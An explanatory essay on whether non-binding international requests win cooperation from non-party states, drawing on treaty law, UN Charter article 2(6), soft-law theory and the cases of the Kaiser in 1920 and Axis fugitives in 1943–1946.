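# Whether non-binding international requests secure cooperation from non-parties

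## What a request to an outside state is, and how to tell whether it worked

Governments and international courts often want something done in a country over which they have no authority. In 1920, for example, the Allies asked the Netherlands, which had been neutral in the war, to hand over the former German Kaiser. An international court may want an arrest in a state that never joined its statute, and states that impose sanctions may want banks in other countries to comply with them. Where no treaty obliges the other government to help, they usually make a request, which can be a call, invitation, urging or recommendation and creates no legal duty for the state it addresses.

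The requesting side is the party that asks, which can be a single state, a coalition, a court or an organisation. The host state is the state on whose territory the wanted person or thing is located. Requests have concerned suspects, cargoes, gold and bank accounts, and they can also concern artificial intelligence. Frontier compute means the advanced AI chips and data centres needed to train or run the most capable models. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone with a copy of them and enough chips can run the model.

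Host states' responses to requests have ranged from full compliance to flat refusal. The law leaves them free to refuse, so it does not explain why many comply.

### Why a treaty does not bind outsiders

The *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, the 1969 agreement that codifies how treaties work, calls a state outside a given treaty a "third State." Under article 34, a treaty creates neither obligations nor rights for a third state without its consent. Article 35 allows an obligation only if the parties intend the provision to create it and the third state accepts it expressly and in writing. Article 36 is looser about rights and presumes the third state's assent until that state indicates otherwise.

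Lawyers know the rule by the Latin maxim *pacta tertiis nec nocent nec prosunt*, which means that agreements neither harm nor benefit third parties. The commentary *Article 34 General rule regarding third States* traces the rule to the sovereignty and independence of states, and adds that it is not absolute. The main qualification is that, under article 38 of the Convention, a treaty rule can also become customary international law, which binds states that never signed the treaty. Customary law arises when states follow a general practice because they believe the law requires it.

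The rule is much older than the Convention. *Regional Enforcement Action under the United Nations Charter* (McNeill, 1975) traces it through the rulings of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the world court of the interwar years. In 1929 that court held that the Treaty of Versailles bound Switzerland, which had not joined it, only to the extent that Switzerland had accepted it.

The founding Covenant of the League of Nations, the forerunner of the UN, contained the same idea. When a member had a dispute with an outside state, article 17 required the League to *invite* that state to accept the obligations of membership for that dispute. The state could ignore the invitation, and it could face sanctions only if it then went to war against a member.

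Finland had complained that Soviet Russia was breaking a 1920 treaty between them, and in 1923 the League's Council referred the matter to the court. Georgy Chicherin, the Soviet foreign minister, replied by telegram that his government "categorically refuses" to take part and would regard any attempt to apply article 17 as a hostile act. The court declined to proceed without Russia's consent.

### The dispute over article 2(6) of the UN Charter

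Article 2(6) of the UN Charter places a duty on the organisation, which "shall ensure" that non-members act in accordance with its principles so far as international peace and security require. The clause looks like an exception because, on a quick reading, it seems to place that duty on non-members.

The drafting history favours the closer reading. According to McNeill, the text agreed at Dumbarton Oaks in 1944 had "should", and the San Francisco conference of 1945 changed this to "shall", which the presiding delegate dismissed as a matter of form. Several delegations worried that binding outsiders would contradict customary law. Belgium proposed an amendment stating explicitly that the organisation spoke for the whole international legal community, which would at least have supplied a legal basis for binding them, but the conference did not take it up. The jurist Hans Kelsen, the leading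 proponent of the view that article 2(6) binds non-members, called the attempt to bind them "revolutionary" and conceded that it did not conform to the general international law of the time. Most writers thought the article did not bind non-members. A reader's comment on Opinio Juris' *Quick Bleg About the Security Council* (2013) quotes one of them, Eric David, who holds that India was mistaken to describe the clause as imposing obligations on non-members.

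The best judicial support for Kelsen's side is the International Court of Justice's *Advisory Opinion on the Legal Consequences for States of the Continued Presence* (1971), which dealt with South Africa's occupation of Namibia. The judges found, by 11 votes to 4, that UN members were "under obligation" in the matter and that it was "incumbent" on non-members to assist the UN's action. McNeill reads "incumbent" as a warning that non-members dealt with South Africa over Namibia at their own risk, because the UN and its members would not recognise the results. On this reading, non-members broke no duty by doing so. The change of wording fits McNeill's view, but the court might also have chosen it to leave open whether non-members had a duty.

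Olvera Amado (2024) argues in *Binding or Not?* for a binding effect on outside states, on the grounds that the UN Charter is no ordinary treaty and that its aims would fail if outsiders could ignore it. One of his examples is Security Council Resolution 82 of 1950, which called on North Korea, then outside the UN, to stop its attack on the South. But he rests the duty on article 2(5), which addresses members. The Korean example also concerns what the Council may do against an outsider that threatens the peace, rather than whether an outsider must help against someone else.

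State practice supports the same conclusion. After the white minority government of Southern Rhodesia declared independence from Britain in 1965, the Security Council ordered members to impose sanctions and urged non-members to do the same. Two non-members replied in early 1967. Switzerland wrote that "as a neutral State" it could not submit to mandatory UN sanctions, while West Germany reported that it had adopted a number of the measures although it was not a member. Although they differed on whether to take part, both governments held that they were not obliged to, and the Council did not contradict either. In 1972 the Council urged all states to apply the sanctions in line with their "obligations" under article 2(6), but McNeill finds little basis for such an obligation in the earlier resolutions.

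The UN now has 193 members, so article 2(6) applies to very few states. Most outside states today are non-parties to something else, such as a court's statute, a regional bloc, an export control arrangement or a group of financial regulators. A Security Council decision can bind nearly all of them because they are UN members, provided that no permanent member vetoes it. If the Council cannot agree or chooses not to issue a binding decision, the remaining option is a request.

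### The verbs, and three kinds of outsider

A text's verb usually determines whether it is a command or a request. Under article 25 of the UN Charter, members agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions, which are normally marked by the verb "decides". "Urges", "recommends" and "invites" ordinarily signal a request. In 1947, for example, the Council *recommended* that Britain and Albania take their dispute over British warships that had struck mines in the Corfu Channel to the International Court of Justice.

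In Resolution 1593 of March 2005, the Security Council referred the atrocities in Darfur to the International Criminal Court, and it both ordered and requested cooperation in a single paragraph. That paragraph decided that Sudan and the other parties to the conflict "shall" cooperate with the court, recognised that states outside the court's statute had no obligation under it, and *urged* all states to cooperate. Sudan had not joined the statute either, so its duty came from its UN membership. The statute by itself allows the court only to "invite" non-parties to help, under article 87(5).

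"Calls upon" is harder to classify. In the Namibia case, the International Court of Justice treated a paragraph that opened with those words as binding on UN members. The Court said that whether a resolution binds should be judged from its terms, the discussions that led to it, the Charter provisions that the Council invoked and any other circumstances that might help. This test leaves room for disagreement, even among Council members. In March 2024 the Council adopted Resolution 2728, which "demands" a ceasefire in Gaza for the month of Ramadan. Olvera Amado records that the United States, which had abstained, described the resolution as non-binding, while China and Mozambique maintained that Council resolutions bind.

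Some lawyers argue that customary law turns certain requests into duties. Zhu (2006), in *On co-operation by states not party to the International Criminal Court*, starts from the Geneva Conventions, whose parties (191 states by March 2005) undertake to "ensure respect" for the laws of war. Zhu infers that even states outside the ICC's statute must cooperate with it over serious war crimes. The premise is strong, since the International Court of Justice ruled in 1986 that this undertaking reflects general principles of humanitarian law as well as treaty text. The inference is weaker because, as Zhu grants, the Conventions leave unclear which steps a state must take. At minimum, the duty is only to try not to block the ICC's work, which gives little guidance to a government deciding whether to arrest a particular person. Zhu also takes Resolution 1593 as proof that all non-parties must cooperate,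 but this is hard to reconcile with its text, in which the Security Council only "urges" cooperation from everyone except the parties to the conflict.

The states that receive requests differ too. A *neutral state* takes no side in a war and claims the corresponding legal status. A *non-party* has not joined the treaty or organisation on whose behalf it is asked to act, and *non-member* is the narrower term for a state outside an organisation. Switzerland in 1967 was both neutral and a non-member of the UN. West Germany was also a non-member but belonged to NATO, so it could hardly plead neutrality. Sudan in 2005 was a UN member but a non-party to the court's statute. These labels affect the grounds on which a state can refuse. A non-party can say that it never promised anything, and a neutral state can add that helping one side would compromise its standing with the other.

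### Why anyone relies on a request

Legal scholars classify most non-binding instruments as "soft law". *International Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer 2010) defines this as non-binding rules or instruments that either shape how states understand their binding obligations or amount to promises on which others come to rely. It places soft law on a spectrum between treaties and pure politics. The SALT II arms agreement shows how hard it can be to place an agreement on that spectrum. President Carter signed it in 1979 but gave up on ratification after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, and the Reagan administration announced in 1982 that it would not ratify it. Both superpowers nonetheless followed its limits for several years, each on condition that the other did.

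Guzman and Meyer offer four explanations for why states that could sign a treaty so often choose something weaker. In the simplest, the states only need to settle on a common rule that each will then want to follow, so binding force adds nothing. The second, which they call loss avoidance, is that punishing a violation creates a net loss for the states involved. A state that breaks a treaty loses reputation, and no other state gains what it lost. If the others retaliate, that harms both sides. A binding text deters more violations but makes each remaining one more damaging for everyone, and past some point the extra deterrence does not make up for the added damage. The third explanation is flexibility. States unsure whether today's rule will suit tomorrow's conditions leave room for one of them to depart from it and lead the others to follow. The fourth concerns tribunals and international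 organisations, whose non-binding interpretations shape what is expected of every state under the underlying rule, including states that would never have agreed to the interpretation.

A later chapter, *Soft Law* (Guzman and Meyer, 2014), extended the account to bodies such as the UN General Assembly, where states develop non-binding rules together.

The theory needs adjusting for non-parties because it explains a choice between a treaty and a non-binding instrument. The requesting side often has no such choice, since article 35 makes any binding obligation depend on the host's written acceptance. Loss avoidance still helps explain why the requesting side may not press for that acceptance. A host that turns down a request has broken no law, so nobody has to respond to a breach, and the requesting side can return the next year with better terms. Guzman and Meyer also expect a state to offer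 more in substance when the text does not bind it, which is another reason to prefer an informal promise.

The drawback of a non-binding request is its weak influence. Guzman and Meyer share the consensus view that soft law affects behaviour less than hard law does, all else equal. A request that the host never agreed to should affect its behaviour even less. If the host does act, its reasons must come largely from outside the text.

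### The host state's choice

That outside force is a lever: something the requesting side can give or withhold that the host state values. A simple inequality shows how levers enter the decision. The host cooperates when

B + (p × S) > D + O

Here B is the benefits on offer, S is the size of the penalty that may follow a refusal, and p is the host's estimate of the probability that the penalty will follow. D is the domestic harm from cooperating, such as voter anger, lost trade or a quarrel with the army. O is the harm from offending the other side, meaning the enemy belligerent, the sanctioned government or whoever else the request targets.

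As an illustration in arbitrary units, suppose the two costs total 10, the benefit is 2 and the penalty is 40. If the host puts the probability of the penalty at 0.1, the left side is 2 + 4 = 6, which is less than 10, and the host refuses. If it puts the probability at 0.25, the left side is 2 + 10 = 12, and it complies. The threshold is 0.2. The penalty is the same size in both cases, so the host's decision changes only because its estimate of the probability does.

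The requesting side can also lower the tipping point to 0.1 by doubling the penalty from 40 to 80 or by raising the benefit from 2 to 6. In this example, four more units of reward have the same effect as forty more units of threatened penalty, because the host discounts the threat by its doubts but treats the reward as certain. If the host doubted the reward, it would discount that too.

The probability p depends on the chance that the requesting side notices non-cooperation and the chance that it then responds. Both were low under the Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s, even though its parties had all accepted legal limits. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) describes violations by both the United States and Japan. The treaty capped aircraft carriers converted from battle cruisers at 33,000 tons, but the American *Lexington*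 and *Saratoga* came closer to 36,000. Japan broke the rules more systematically and often in secret. The United States missed most of the Japanese violations, and domestic politics held it back from responding to those it knew about. If legal duty could not make up for a low p there, a request to a non-party, which has no such duty, is even less likely to.

A penalty also has to depend on the host's answer. Suppose the host in the example expects a 0.25 chance of the penalty if it refuses and a 0.1 chance even if it complies. Cooperating then lowers that risk by only 0.15, which is worth 6 units, and the total of 8 is too little to secure cooperation. A requesting side that punishes indiscriminately, or that cannot promise to stop, gives the host less reason to cooperate.

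The inequality matches the standard that Downs and colleagues set for enforcement in general. A punishment must hurt the violator at least as much as the violation benefits it. Whether the punishment is proportionate to the harm done to others is a question of fairness and does not affect whether it deters. In their model, two countries would each charge tariffs of 100 percent without an agreement. To sustain a mutual cut of 5 percent, each must threaten the other with two periods of retaliation. As the cuts deepen, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the deal, and even a threat of permanent retaliation supports a cut of no more than 37.19 percent. The exact figures depend on the payoffs and an assumed interest rate of 5 percent, but in general, a request for a large concession needs much more leverage behind it than a request for a small one.

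Abram Chayes and Antonia Chayes, the best-known members of what Downs and colleagues call the managerial school, see states as less calculating. They found that states generally keep their treaties with little enforcement, and they blame most failures on vague texts, weak administrations and social or economic changes that no government controls. Their remedies are better dispute settlement, technical and financial help, and openness about who is doing what. This is a useful correction for requests, because the inequality covers a host's willingness to cooperate but not its ability. A government may be willing to hand over a suspect whom its police cannot find, and in that case advice or money will achieve more than a threat. The officials who must do the work may also face burdens that the minister who made the promise does not.

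### Four grades of outcome

Promising to cooperate and cooperating are separate acts, so a yes or no doesn't describe the result of a request well. Four grades capture most of the differences between results.

| Grade | What the host state does | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declines, or lets the request lapse | A negative reply, or none after a reasonable time |
| Assurance | Promises to cooperate before it has to do anything | A diplomatic note, a public statement, a new law |
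| Partial execution | Performs some of what the requesting side asked, or performs it too late to serve the full purpose | People, tonnes, accounts or machines delivered, as a share of the number requested |
| Full execution | Performs all of it in time | The same count, preferably from a source other than the host |

Giving an assurance is attractive to a host because it can bring the benefit immediately and delay the burden of complying, which also makes the assurance poor evidence that the request worked. If a host promises to hand over 100 people and hands over only 30, the request counts as accepted in a tally of diplomatic replies but as only 30 percent fulfilled in a count of arrivals.

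The replies on Rhodesia show how much the grade depends on the evidence. In its letter, Switzerland refused to accept the sanctions as an obligation, but the letter doesn't show what happened to Swiss trade with Rhodesia afterwards. West Germany went beyond an assurance and reported measures already in place. Grading those measures as partial or full execution would require trade figures.

### Selection and the missing comparison

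A high rate of compliance can mislead even when every case is graded correctly. Downs and colleagues illustrate this with a school board member who suspects that orchestra rehearsals waste money. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district, which has cut rehearsals by 75 percent, and fifteen in a district that has not cut them. Both orchestras make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals do not matter, but her own orchestra may have switched to easier pieces. States also choose their treaties, and they rarely spend years negotiating agreements that they expect someone to break. Good compliance without enforcement may mean either that enforcement is unnecessary or that governments avoided the agreements that would have needed it.

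To separate the two, Downs and colleagues look at depth, which they define as how far an agreement makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Several celebrated agreements were shallow by this measure. The first SALT agreement froze land-based missile launchers at existing numbers when the United States was building none. SALT II let the total number of nuclear weapons grow by 50 to 70 percent. Under the Montreal Protocol, the treaty on gases that damage the ozone layer, most of the cuts in emissions came before ratification. World trade also fits their theory, but as a case of deeper cooperation. When governments agreed to much deeper trade commitments in the 1990s, they also made retaliation against violators close to automatic.

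The evidence has gaps. The treaties that cut missiles and conventional forces at the end of the Cold War were deep but had little enforcement behind them. Downs and colleagues answer that the Soviet system collapsed at about the same time, which makes the old trend a poor baseline. That is reasonable, but it shows that their conclusion depends heavily on the choice of baseline. They also call their own measures of depth crude.

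Requests invite the same error, perhaps more strongly, because asking takes little effort and diplomats can sound out a government in private first. Suppose a coalition approaches 20 governments, 16 of which it already knows to be willing, and 17 comply. The success rate is 85 percent, but if the 16 would have acted unasked, the request changed one outcome. The rate also doesn't show how the governments the coalition didn't approach would have answered.

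Selection can also make pressure look less effective than it is. Requesting sides tend to save open threats for hosts that have already turned down a polite approach, so the cases with the heaviest pressure are also the hardest. A government may even publish a request it expects the host to reject, because it cares more about its audience at home. Comparing the success rates of mild and forceful requests without considering why each host received the kind it did can therefore make pressure appear to reduce cooperation when it actually increases it.

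A request can also seem to have worked when the host would have done the same thing anyway. West Germany's measures against Rhodesia may not show that the Security Council's appeal worked, because Bonn had reasons to support Britain, a NATO ally and the country most directly concerned, whatever the Council wrote. McNeill notes a related problem, that a state that cooperates for fear of political consequences gives no evidence that it felt legally bound. The action alone does not show whether the host acted on principle, under pressure or according to its own plans.

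Nobody can observe what a state would have done without an agreement, so Downs and colleagues suggest two rough substitutes, the state's position on the day of the agreement or a projection of the trend before it. Both can also be used for requests. An investigator can ask what the host was doing just before the request arrived, whether its conduct was already shifting, and what else changed in the same months, such as the course of a war. Sometimes these checks raise the estimate of what a request achieved. A host that was about to expand its trade with the target but instead holds it level has given something up, even though its exports have not changed.

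## Appeals to principle: the Kaiser in 1920 and Axis fugitives in 1943–1946

In both world wars the Allies asked neutral countries to deny refuge to enemy leaders, and both times they argued mainly from justice and international solidarity. The Netherlands refused to give up the former German emperor in 1920, but in 1944 almost every neutral government the Allies approached gave some form of promise. The appeal to principle alone therefore can't explain why the answers differed.

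### The request for the Kaiser

William II fled to the Netherlands in November 1918, and the Allies wrote a plan for his trial into the peace treaty. The US State Department's *Penalties (Art. 227 to 230)* reprints the relevant articles of the Treaty of Versailles and summarises the correspondence that followed. In Article 227, the Allies accused William of "a supreme offence against international morality and the sanctity of treaties" and provided for five judges, one each from the United States, Britain, France, Italy and Japan. In its last paragraph, they undertook to "address a request" to the Dutch government for his surrender. Under Article 228, by contrast, Germany "shall hand over" people accused of war crimes. The Netherlands, unlike Germany, was not a party to the treaty, and the drafters evidently knew that they could only ask the Dutch.

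The Allies asked on 28 June 1919, the day of the signing. They wrote that William represented Germany's military party, whose hopes would revive if he remained at large. They also offered to relieve a neutral country of the heavy and thankless job of guarding him. The Dutch foreign minister replied briefly on 7 July that his government knew its international obligations, had met them, and would decide the matter as a sovereign state.

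The Allies sent a second note on 16 January 1920, within a week of the treaty's entry into force, and this time called it an "official demand". Its tone was firmer, but its legal case was weaker because it now described the trial as "an act of high international policy" that took legal form only to protect the accused. This helped the Dutch, who answered on 23 January that they had no international duty to join in other governments' policy. They denied having any obligation like Germany's under article 228, and added that their country had always been a refuge for the defeated in international conflicts. They said they would support a League of Nations court if one were created to try acts that an earlier statute had made criminal. The Peace Palace Library's account of the case attributes the refusal to the retroactive nature of the charges.

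The Allies tried again on 14 February, and the Dutch repeated their answer on 2 March. The Spectator (1920) had commented in January that any Dutch government would have replied in the same way, and that the Allies must have expected this since November 1918.

The Dutch did restrict William's freedom. A royal decree assigned him a place of internment in the province of Utrecht, and the government took responsibility for guarding him and controlling his letters and outside contacts. The British prime minister, David Lloyd George, acknowledged this for the Allies on 24 March and warned that the Netherlands alone would be responsible if William became a centre of reactionary propaganda. That never happened, and according to the US State Department, William had no political influence on Germany in the nearly 23 years before his death in 1941.

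It is hard to say how much of this the request achieved. The internment gave the Allies most of what their first note had sought on security grounds, but the Dutch had their own reasons to keep a former emperor quiet so close to the republic that had replaced him. The Dutch conceded nothing on the trial itself, which the Allies had defended to the Germans as a matter of justice and a possible deterrent.

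Some British members of Parliament wanted stronger measures. In February 1920 one of them asked whether the government would treat continued Dutch refusals as an unfriendly act and break off relations. Lloyd George avoided the question, saying only that the Dutch had not had time to answer the latest note (Hansard, 1920). By July the Netherlands had joined the League, and another member asked whether Britain would get the League to press it. Andrew Bonar Law, replying for the government, said no, because he doubted that the League would have more effect than the Allies had (Hansard, 1920). He may well have been right, since joining the League did not commit a state to surrendering fugitives.

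Lord Vansittart, a former head of the Foreign Office, later told the House of Lords that Britain had given way less out of respect for neutrality than because it was "war-weary, rather spineless" (Hansard, 1945). He had often heard people say at the time that a trial would have been embarrassing anyway. Vansittart was arguing for a tougher policy in 1945, so he had a motive to blame weakness, but the ministers' answers in 1920 fit his account. In the earlier inequality, the Dutch could put the probability of a penalty close to zero.

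A legal duty might not have changed the result. Germany had a legal duty to surrender the people the Allies accused, and in February 1920 the Allies sent it a list of over 900. Kurt von Lersner, Germany's representative in Paris, returned the list and resigned, writing that no German official would help to carry out the demand. The Allies then let Germany try the accused at Leipzig and cut the list to 45. The court tried twelve people from the British, Belgian and French lists and convicted six. In 1922 a commission of Allied jurists recommended that Germany hand over the remaining accused, but the Allies did not try to enforce this.

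### Asking before anyone had fled

After Mussolini fell from power in July 1943, rumours spread that he would escape to a neutral country. Roosevelt (1943), in *Statement Warning Neutral Nations Against Asylum for War Criminals*, said he found it "difficult to believe" that any neutral would take in Axis leaders. The United States would regard asylum for them as inconsistent with the principles for which the Allies were fighting. He said he hoped neutrals would refuse, but made no specific threat. Britain published a similar text "calling upon" neutrals to refuse asylum, and the Soviet Union approached the neutrals with which it had relations.

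According to Hansard, Viscount Simon, the Lord Chancellor, told the Lords in the 1945 debate that the British government had deliberately avoided claiming a legal right in its wording. He said such a claim would have started a dispute among international lawyers and might well have been "a not very good argument".

Neither Roosevelt's statement nor the British one asked for a reply, but some governments sent one. In its reply, which Tittmann (1943) passed on to Washington in *Mr. Harold H. Tittmann, Jr., Assistant to the Personal Representative*, the Holy See promised to follow natural and international law and "the dictates of Christian charity", which left it free to do almost anything.

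In August 1944, with Allied armies advancing through France, the United States began asking individual governments for assurances. The US State Department's *The Secretary of State to the Minister in Ireland (Gray)* (1944), a telegram from Secretary of State Cordell Hull that September, sets out the request. Hull wanted each neutral to refuse entry to Axis leaders and "their criminal henchmen". He also wanted Ireland to promise to return any who got in anyway to their own countries or make them available for justice. Hull wrote that the United States did not question the right of asylum as such.

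Sweden's answer was among the firmest. Johnson (1944), in *The Minister in Sweden (Johnson) to the Secretary of State*, reported that two ministries were drafting instructions for the police, customs, armed forces and frontier guards, and the government announced the policy on 5 September. JTA's *Swedish Statesman Urges Sweden to Deny Asylum to Germans* shows that the idea also had support within Sweden, describing an article in which Östen Undén, a former foreign minister, argued for turning away those responsible for deporting Jews to death camps. Sweden might therefore have adopted much the same policy without an American request.

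Switzerland promised less. Its foreign minister, Marcel Pilet-Golaz, told the American minister in Bern only that the government would be "most prudent" (Harrison, 1944, *The Minister in Switzerland (Harrison) to the Secretary of State*). The Swiss would turn away members of the Gestapo and intern German soldiers, including the SS. They would decide each case by its effect on Swiss security and interests, and Pilet-Golaz expected trouble over prominent army officers. Hull considered this a favourable response. In November, a clearer written Swiss statement ruled out asylum for people who had broken the laws of war and whose past conduct showed contempt for law and humanity.

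Spain told the British ambassador that it did not intend to give war criminals asylum. When Anthony Eden, the foreign secretary, reported this to Parliament (Hansard, 1944), a member asked what use the promise would be if the criminals arrived under assumed names. Eden replied that human ingenuity might be able to deal with that. *The Ambassador in Spain (Hayes) to the Secretary of State* (1944) describes a conversation about asylum in which Hayes, the American ambassador, also demanded a prompt end to the German air service to Spain. Franco's government was meanwhile trying to repair its reputation, and the Manawatu Times' *Spain Has Nothing in Common With Nazism* (1944) carried an embassy statement answering Moscow radio's charges that Spain would hide fugitives.

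Portugal was harder to persuade. Norweb (1944), in *The Ambassador in Portugal (Norweb) to the Secretary of State*, wrote in August that his British colleague had raised the subject indirectly, by saying that about 40 nations would be "barking at her gates" if Switzerland sheltered Axis fugitives. A few days later António de Oliveira Salazar, the prime minister, asked for a definition of war criminals and said that their cases needed a "juridical" basis. Norweb expected him to refuse fugitives who asked to enter but to apply his own standards to any who got in covertly. In mid-September Salazar was still avoiding a public commitment, and Norweb warned that some of the arguments Washington had supplied would backfire with him.

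Portugal gave its assurance within a month. In Hansard's (1944) version, it promised not to use asylum to let war criminals escape the decisions of "national or international tribunals competent to try them". This met the Allied request while preserving Salazar's point about courts. In between, on 28 September, Hull had disclosed a warning to neutrals that sheltering Axis leaders would lose them American friendship for years to come (Southland Times, *Sanctuary for Axis Leader*, 1944). The timing makes it hard to attribute Portugal's promise to principle alone.

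At the same press conference Hull named Turkey, along with Sweden, Switzerland and Spain, as having either given an assurance or shown that it understood the problems asylum could cause. He did not say which of the two Turkey had done.

Argentina gave the most sweeping assurance. It told Britain in September 1944 that people accused of war crimes would "in no event" enter the country, and Hansard (1945) adds that it would not let them deposit capital or buy property there. An Argentine official complained in the Southland Times' *Axis Influence in Argentina* (1944) that Washington had chosen to ignore this decision. The Americans had some reason for doubt, since Reed (1944), in *The Chargé in Argentina (Reed) to the Secretary of State*, forwarded a police contact's report that same September that officers had orders to go easy on Nazis arrested in an espionage case.

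Fifty years later, the US State Department's *Ex-Nazi Erich Priebke Detained in Argentina* (1994) reported the house arrest of a long-time resident alleged to have taken part in the killing of 335 Italians in 1944. This one case shows that the promise was no guarantee, though it does not show that Argentine officials knowingly let him in.

### Ireland's reserved answer

Robert Brennan, Ireland's envoy in Washington, told Dublin on 20 September 1944 that the State Department was delaying its press release on the neutrals' replies until Ireland, the holdout, answered (*Ordinary code telegram from Robert Brennan to Joseph P. Walshe (Dublin)*). Publicity was therefore itself a form of pressure, because a government that held out would do so publicly while other neutrals took credit for agreeing.

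Ireland replied on 9 October, and a British minister summarised its position in Hansard (1944). Ireland said that the right to grant asylum was "not in question" and that it could give no assurance that would stop it from using that right if justice, charity, or the nation's honour or interest required. It pointed out that no comprehensive international code covered the matter and no generally recognised court existed to judge individual cases. But it also said that throughout the war it had refused entry to foreigners whose presence would damage Irish interests or those of friendly states, had deported any who landed, and did not intend to change this practice. The British answered, in Ireland's own phrase, that harbouring war criminals would certainly be "detrimental to the interests of the Irish people".

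The Americans replied orally on 23 October. Walshe (1944) recorded their four points in *Memorandum by Joseph P. Walshe regarding the United States attitude to asylum*. The United States could not find the assurance it had asked for. It could not see how justice, charity or honour could require Ireland to admit Axis war criminals. It had assumed that Ireland would regard them as undesirable aliens, and it had hoped that Ireland would exercise its sovereignty by openly denying them asylum. The last point was shrewd because it presented refusing asylum as an exercise of sovereignty, the principle the Dutch had cited in 1919 for keeping the Kaiser.

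The disagreement was largely about wording. On 2 November Edward Stettinius, then acting for Hull, asked the Irish diplomat Seán Nunan what would happen if Hitler landed in Ireland by plane. In *Memorandum by Seán Nunan of an interview with Edward R. Stettinius*, Nunan (1944) records replying that the authorities would soon find, arrest and deport him. Nunan would not promise to hand Hitler over to the Allies. He noted, however, that by then the Allies would control the seas and the entry points to Germany, so a deportation on an Irish ship could go ahead. In practice this would have delivered Hitler to them. Stettinius said he was convinced that Ireland's intentions were right, but his political advisers still disliked the text. He asked whether Ireland would change it, and Nunan left that decision to Dublin.

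The replies differ most on what would happen to a fugitive who had already got in:

| Government | Promise on entry or asylum | Promise on surrender |
|---|---|---|
| Sweden | No asylum for people guilty of acts that affront the conscience of humanity | None stated |
| Switzerland | No entry for the Gestapo, other cases on their merits, and a firmer rule in November | None stated |
| Spain | No intention to provide asylum | None stated |
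| Turkey | Reported as agreeing or aware of the problem | None reported |
| Portugal | No asylum that lets war criminals escape competent courts | Implied where such a court exists |
| Argentina | No entry for people accused of war crimes | None stated |
| Ireland | Existing practice of exclusion, with the right of asylum reserved | Deportation to the country of origin |
| Holy See | None | None |

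Eden told the Commons on 6 December 1944 that all the neutrals approached had given "certain assurances", which the government regarded as "not unsatisfactory" (Hansard, 1944). The following March, a member asked when he would drop the phrase and call something satisfactory. Eden replied that he had no plans to, since it seemed "a pretty good description" (Hansard, 1945). The phrase was a fair description of promises that ranged from Sweden's to Ireland's. Eden was judging only the promises, however, and said in the same exchange that, as far as he knew, no wanted enemy leader had yet taken refuge in a neutral country.

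### Why promises came more easily in 1944

The neutrals could agree easily in 1944 because they did not yet have to do anything. Most promised only to keep out people who had not arrived and might never arrive. The Dutch in 1920, by contrast, would have had to arrest a former monarch living in their country and hand him over to his enemies.

The category was also vague. Salazar had asked for a definition, and Nunan defended Ireland's reply by arguing that the Allies had not said clearly who counted as a war criminal. A government could promise to exclude "war criminals" and still decide for itself who they were. In October 1944, after most of the assurances had arrived, the Soviet Union partly addressed this by starting to send neutral governments an illustrated dossier of 1,000 wanted Germans. The New Zealand Herald's *War Criminals* (1944) called it the first practical step by any of the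 Allies based on police methods.

Portugal was more guarded in September 1945, when the United States was corresponding with it about German nationals living there. In its reply, published in the US State Department's *The Portuguese Ministry for Foreign Affairs to the American Embassy in Portugal* (1945), the ministry expressed a wish to cooperate but also referred to "certain fundamental principles" of international relations.

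Fear of Germany probably explains little of the difference between the two episodes, because Germany was beaten in 1920 and close to defeat by the autumn of 1944. The Allies' determination explains more. At Moscow in November 1943 they had pledged to pursue war criminals to the "uttermost ends of the earth". The Soviet embassy in Washington said that Soviet participation in the peace settlement would ensure that Hitler did not escape as the Kaiser had. The neutrals also had more to make up for. In the Lords debate Vansittart listed war materials that Turkey and Portugal had sold to Germany, German troops that Sweden had let through, and soldiers that Spain had sent to fight the Soviet Union. Promising to keep out fugitives was an easy way to improve relations with the winning side.

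The British never made the threat very specific. In April 1945 a member asked Eden to warn neutrals that Britain would treat asylum as an "unfriendly act", a stronger diplomatic term than the 1943 formula. Eden repeated the 1943 formula in Hansard (1945) and added that neutrals knew how seriously the Allies would take it. Simon and Vansittart disagreed about whether this was enough. Vansittart wanted the Lords to declare that neutrals had no right to shelter Axis criminals, and he doubted that Allied governments could "send a few notes and expect the goods to be delivered". Simon could imagine no worse way to persuade the Irish than shouting at them that a British chamber had abolished their rights. The assurances support Simon's view that neutrals could be persuaded to make promises, but they don't settle Vansittart's main concern, which was whether neutrals would deliver.

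### The objection from asylum

Four governments raised versions of the same objection, that a state should not hand over a person when no recognised court or law exists to try him. The Dutch raised it in 1920, Portugal and Ireland in 1944, and El Salvador in 1947.

The objection is weak as a claim about asylum law. Simon pointed out that a fugitive has no right to enter another country. The right belongs to the state, which may admit him and may refuse to give him up. Eden took the same view in March 1945, and Vansittart eventually withdrew his motion. If the right belongs to the host state, a host that turns a fugitive away or surrenders him has waived its own right and has not broken asylum law.

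The objection is stronger as a point about fairness to the accused, and the Dutch had the best case for making it. All five of the Kaiser's judges would have come from the powers that accused him, and the charge was an offence against morality. Germany had proposed an international tribunal of neutrals to try violations of the laws of war, but the Allies would not accept neutral judges for those cases or for the Kaiser's. The objection was weaker by 1944 because many of the crimes were murders under the ordinary law of the countries where they took place. National courts could therefore try them even before the Allies agreed on the charter for the Nuremberg tribunal in August 1945.

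Portugal's scruples look genuine. It had no death penalty, and Norweb noted that it had returned no deserters to Spain without a promise that they would not be executed, even though the two countries had a treaty on the subject. Ireland's argument is less convincing, because Ireland was already deporting unwanted foreigners without waiting for an international court. Both countries' objections support conditions on surrender, such as evidence of guilt and a proper trial, much better than they support indefinite shelter.

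### The General Assembly's two resolutions

The United Nations took up the matter within weeks of its first meeting. On 8 February 1946 the Byelorussian delegate told one of its committees that war criminals were still evading justice in several countries, including some UN members. The record of the UN General Assembly's *Eighth Meeting* (1946) shows broad support with some reservations. The British delegate, one of the chief prosecutors at Nuremberg, said he would gladly hand over some criminals but the countries concerned did not always want them. He also refused to return people who had served in pro-Axis governments for trial by their "ex-accomplices". Poland asked every member to report on its progress in six months. France supported the text but thought the governments of the Security Council's permanent members would obtain more from Spain by acting directly.

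The UN General Assembly adopted *Resolution 3(I), Extradition and Punishment of War Criminals* on 13 February 1946. The resolution recommended that members arrest those responsible for war crimes and send them back to the countries where they had committed them, and it called upon non-members to do the same. The final text took its definitions from the Nuremberg charter, which dealt with part of Salazar's complaint. But it left out the progress report that Poland had wanted from each member, and it did not specify what evidence a host state should receive before giving someone up.

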